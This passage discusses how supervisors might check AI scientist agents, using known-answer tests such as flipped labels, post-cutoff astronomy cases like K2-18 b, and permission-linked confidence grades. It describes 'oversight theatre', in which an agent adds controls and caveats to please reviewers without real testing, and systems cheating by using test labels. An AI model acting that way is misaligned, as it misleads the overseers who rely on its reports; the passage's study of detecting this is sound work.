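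Controls transfer well when someone can build data with a known limit on what a valid analysis can find. Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in a test set. Even a system that had learned the true rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%, so a clearly higher score would have meant that it had used the test labels. Neither system scored clearly higher. Similarly, a supervisor of AI astronomers could give them spectra of a bare rock and count how often they report an atmosphere.

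Bowkis and colleagues suggest building known-answer tests from research problems that people solved after a model's training data ends. Astronomy has some good ones. A model trained on nothing published after 2022 could analyse the Hubble spectrum of K2-18 b, and its supervisors could see whether it reported water or flagged methane as a possible explanation for the signal. Another could look for the faulty calibration in the original ALMA scripts for Venus. Today's models were trained on literature about both cases, so developers would need to train one without it. A handful of cases also wouldn't give a reliable error rate.

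Graded claims would work differently for AI, because a supervisor can attach permissions to the grades. *Keeping AI Scientist Agents Pointed at Reality* proposes that a laboratory might let an agent rank candidates for cheap early tests but require a person with access to the full search history to approve expensive ones. This seems more useful than asking an agent to label its own confidence. The same essay warns of "oversight theatre", in which an agent learns to add controls, caveats and a careful tone because reviewers like them. A scale such as CoLD would be vulnerable to this at the levels that require ruling out alternatives, since an agent can list many rejected explanations without properly testing any of them.

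The remaining option is to wait, which did more than any argument to correct the water claim. AI makes waiting harder by adding to the queue of untested claims. In the essay's example, a laboratory can properly test five candidates while an agent proposes 500, so 99% of the proposals go untested, however promising they look. A supervisor can at least refuse to reward the untested ones as if they had passed. For K2-18 b, an agent would get no credit for detecting DMS until new transits come in, but in the meantime it could get full credit for working out which observation would best distinguish DMS from the alternatives.
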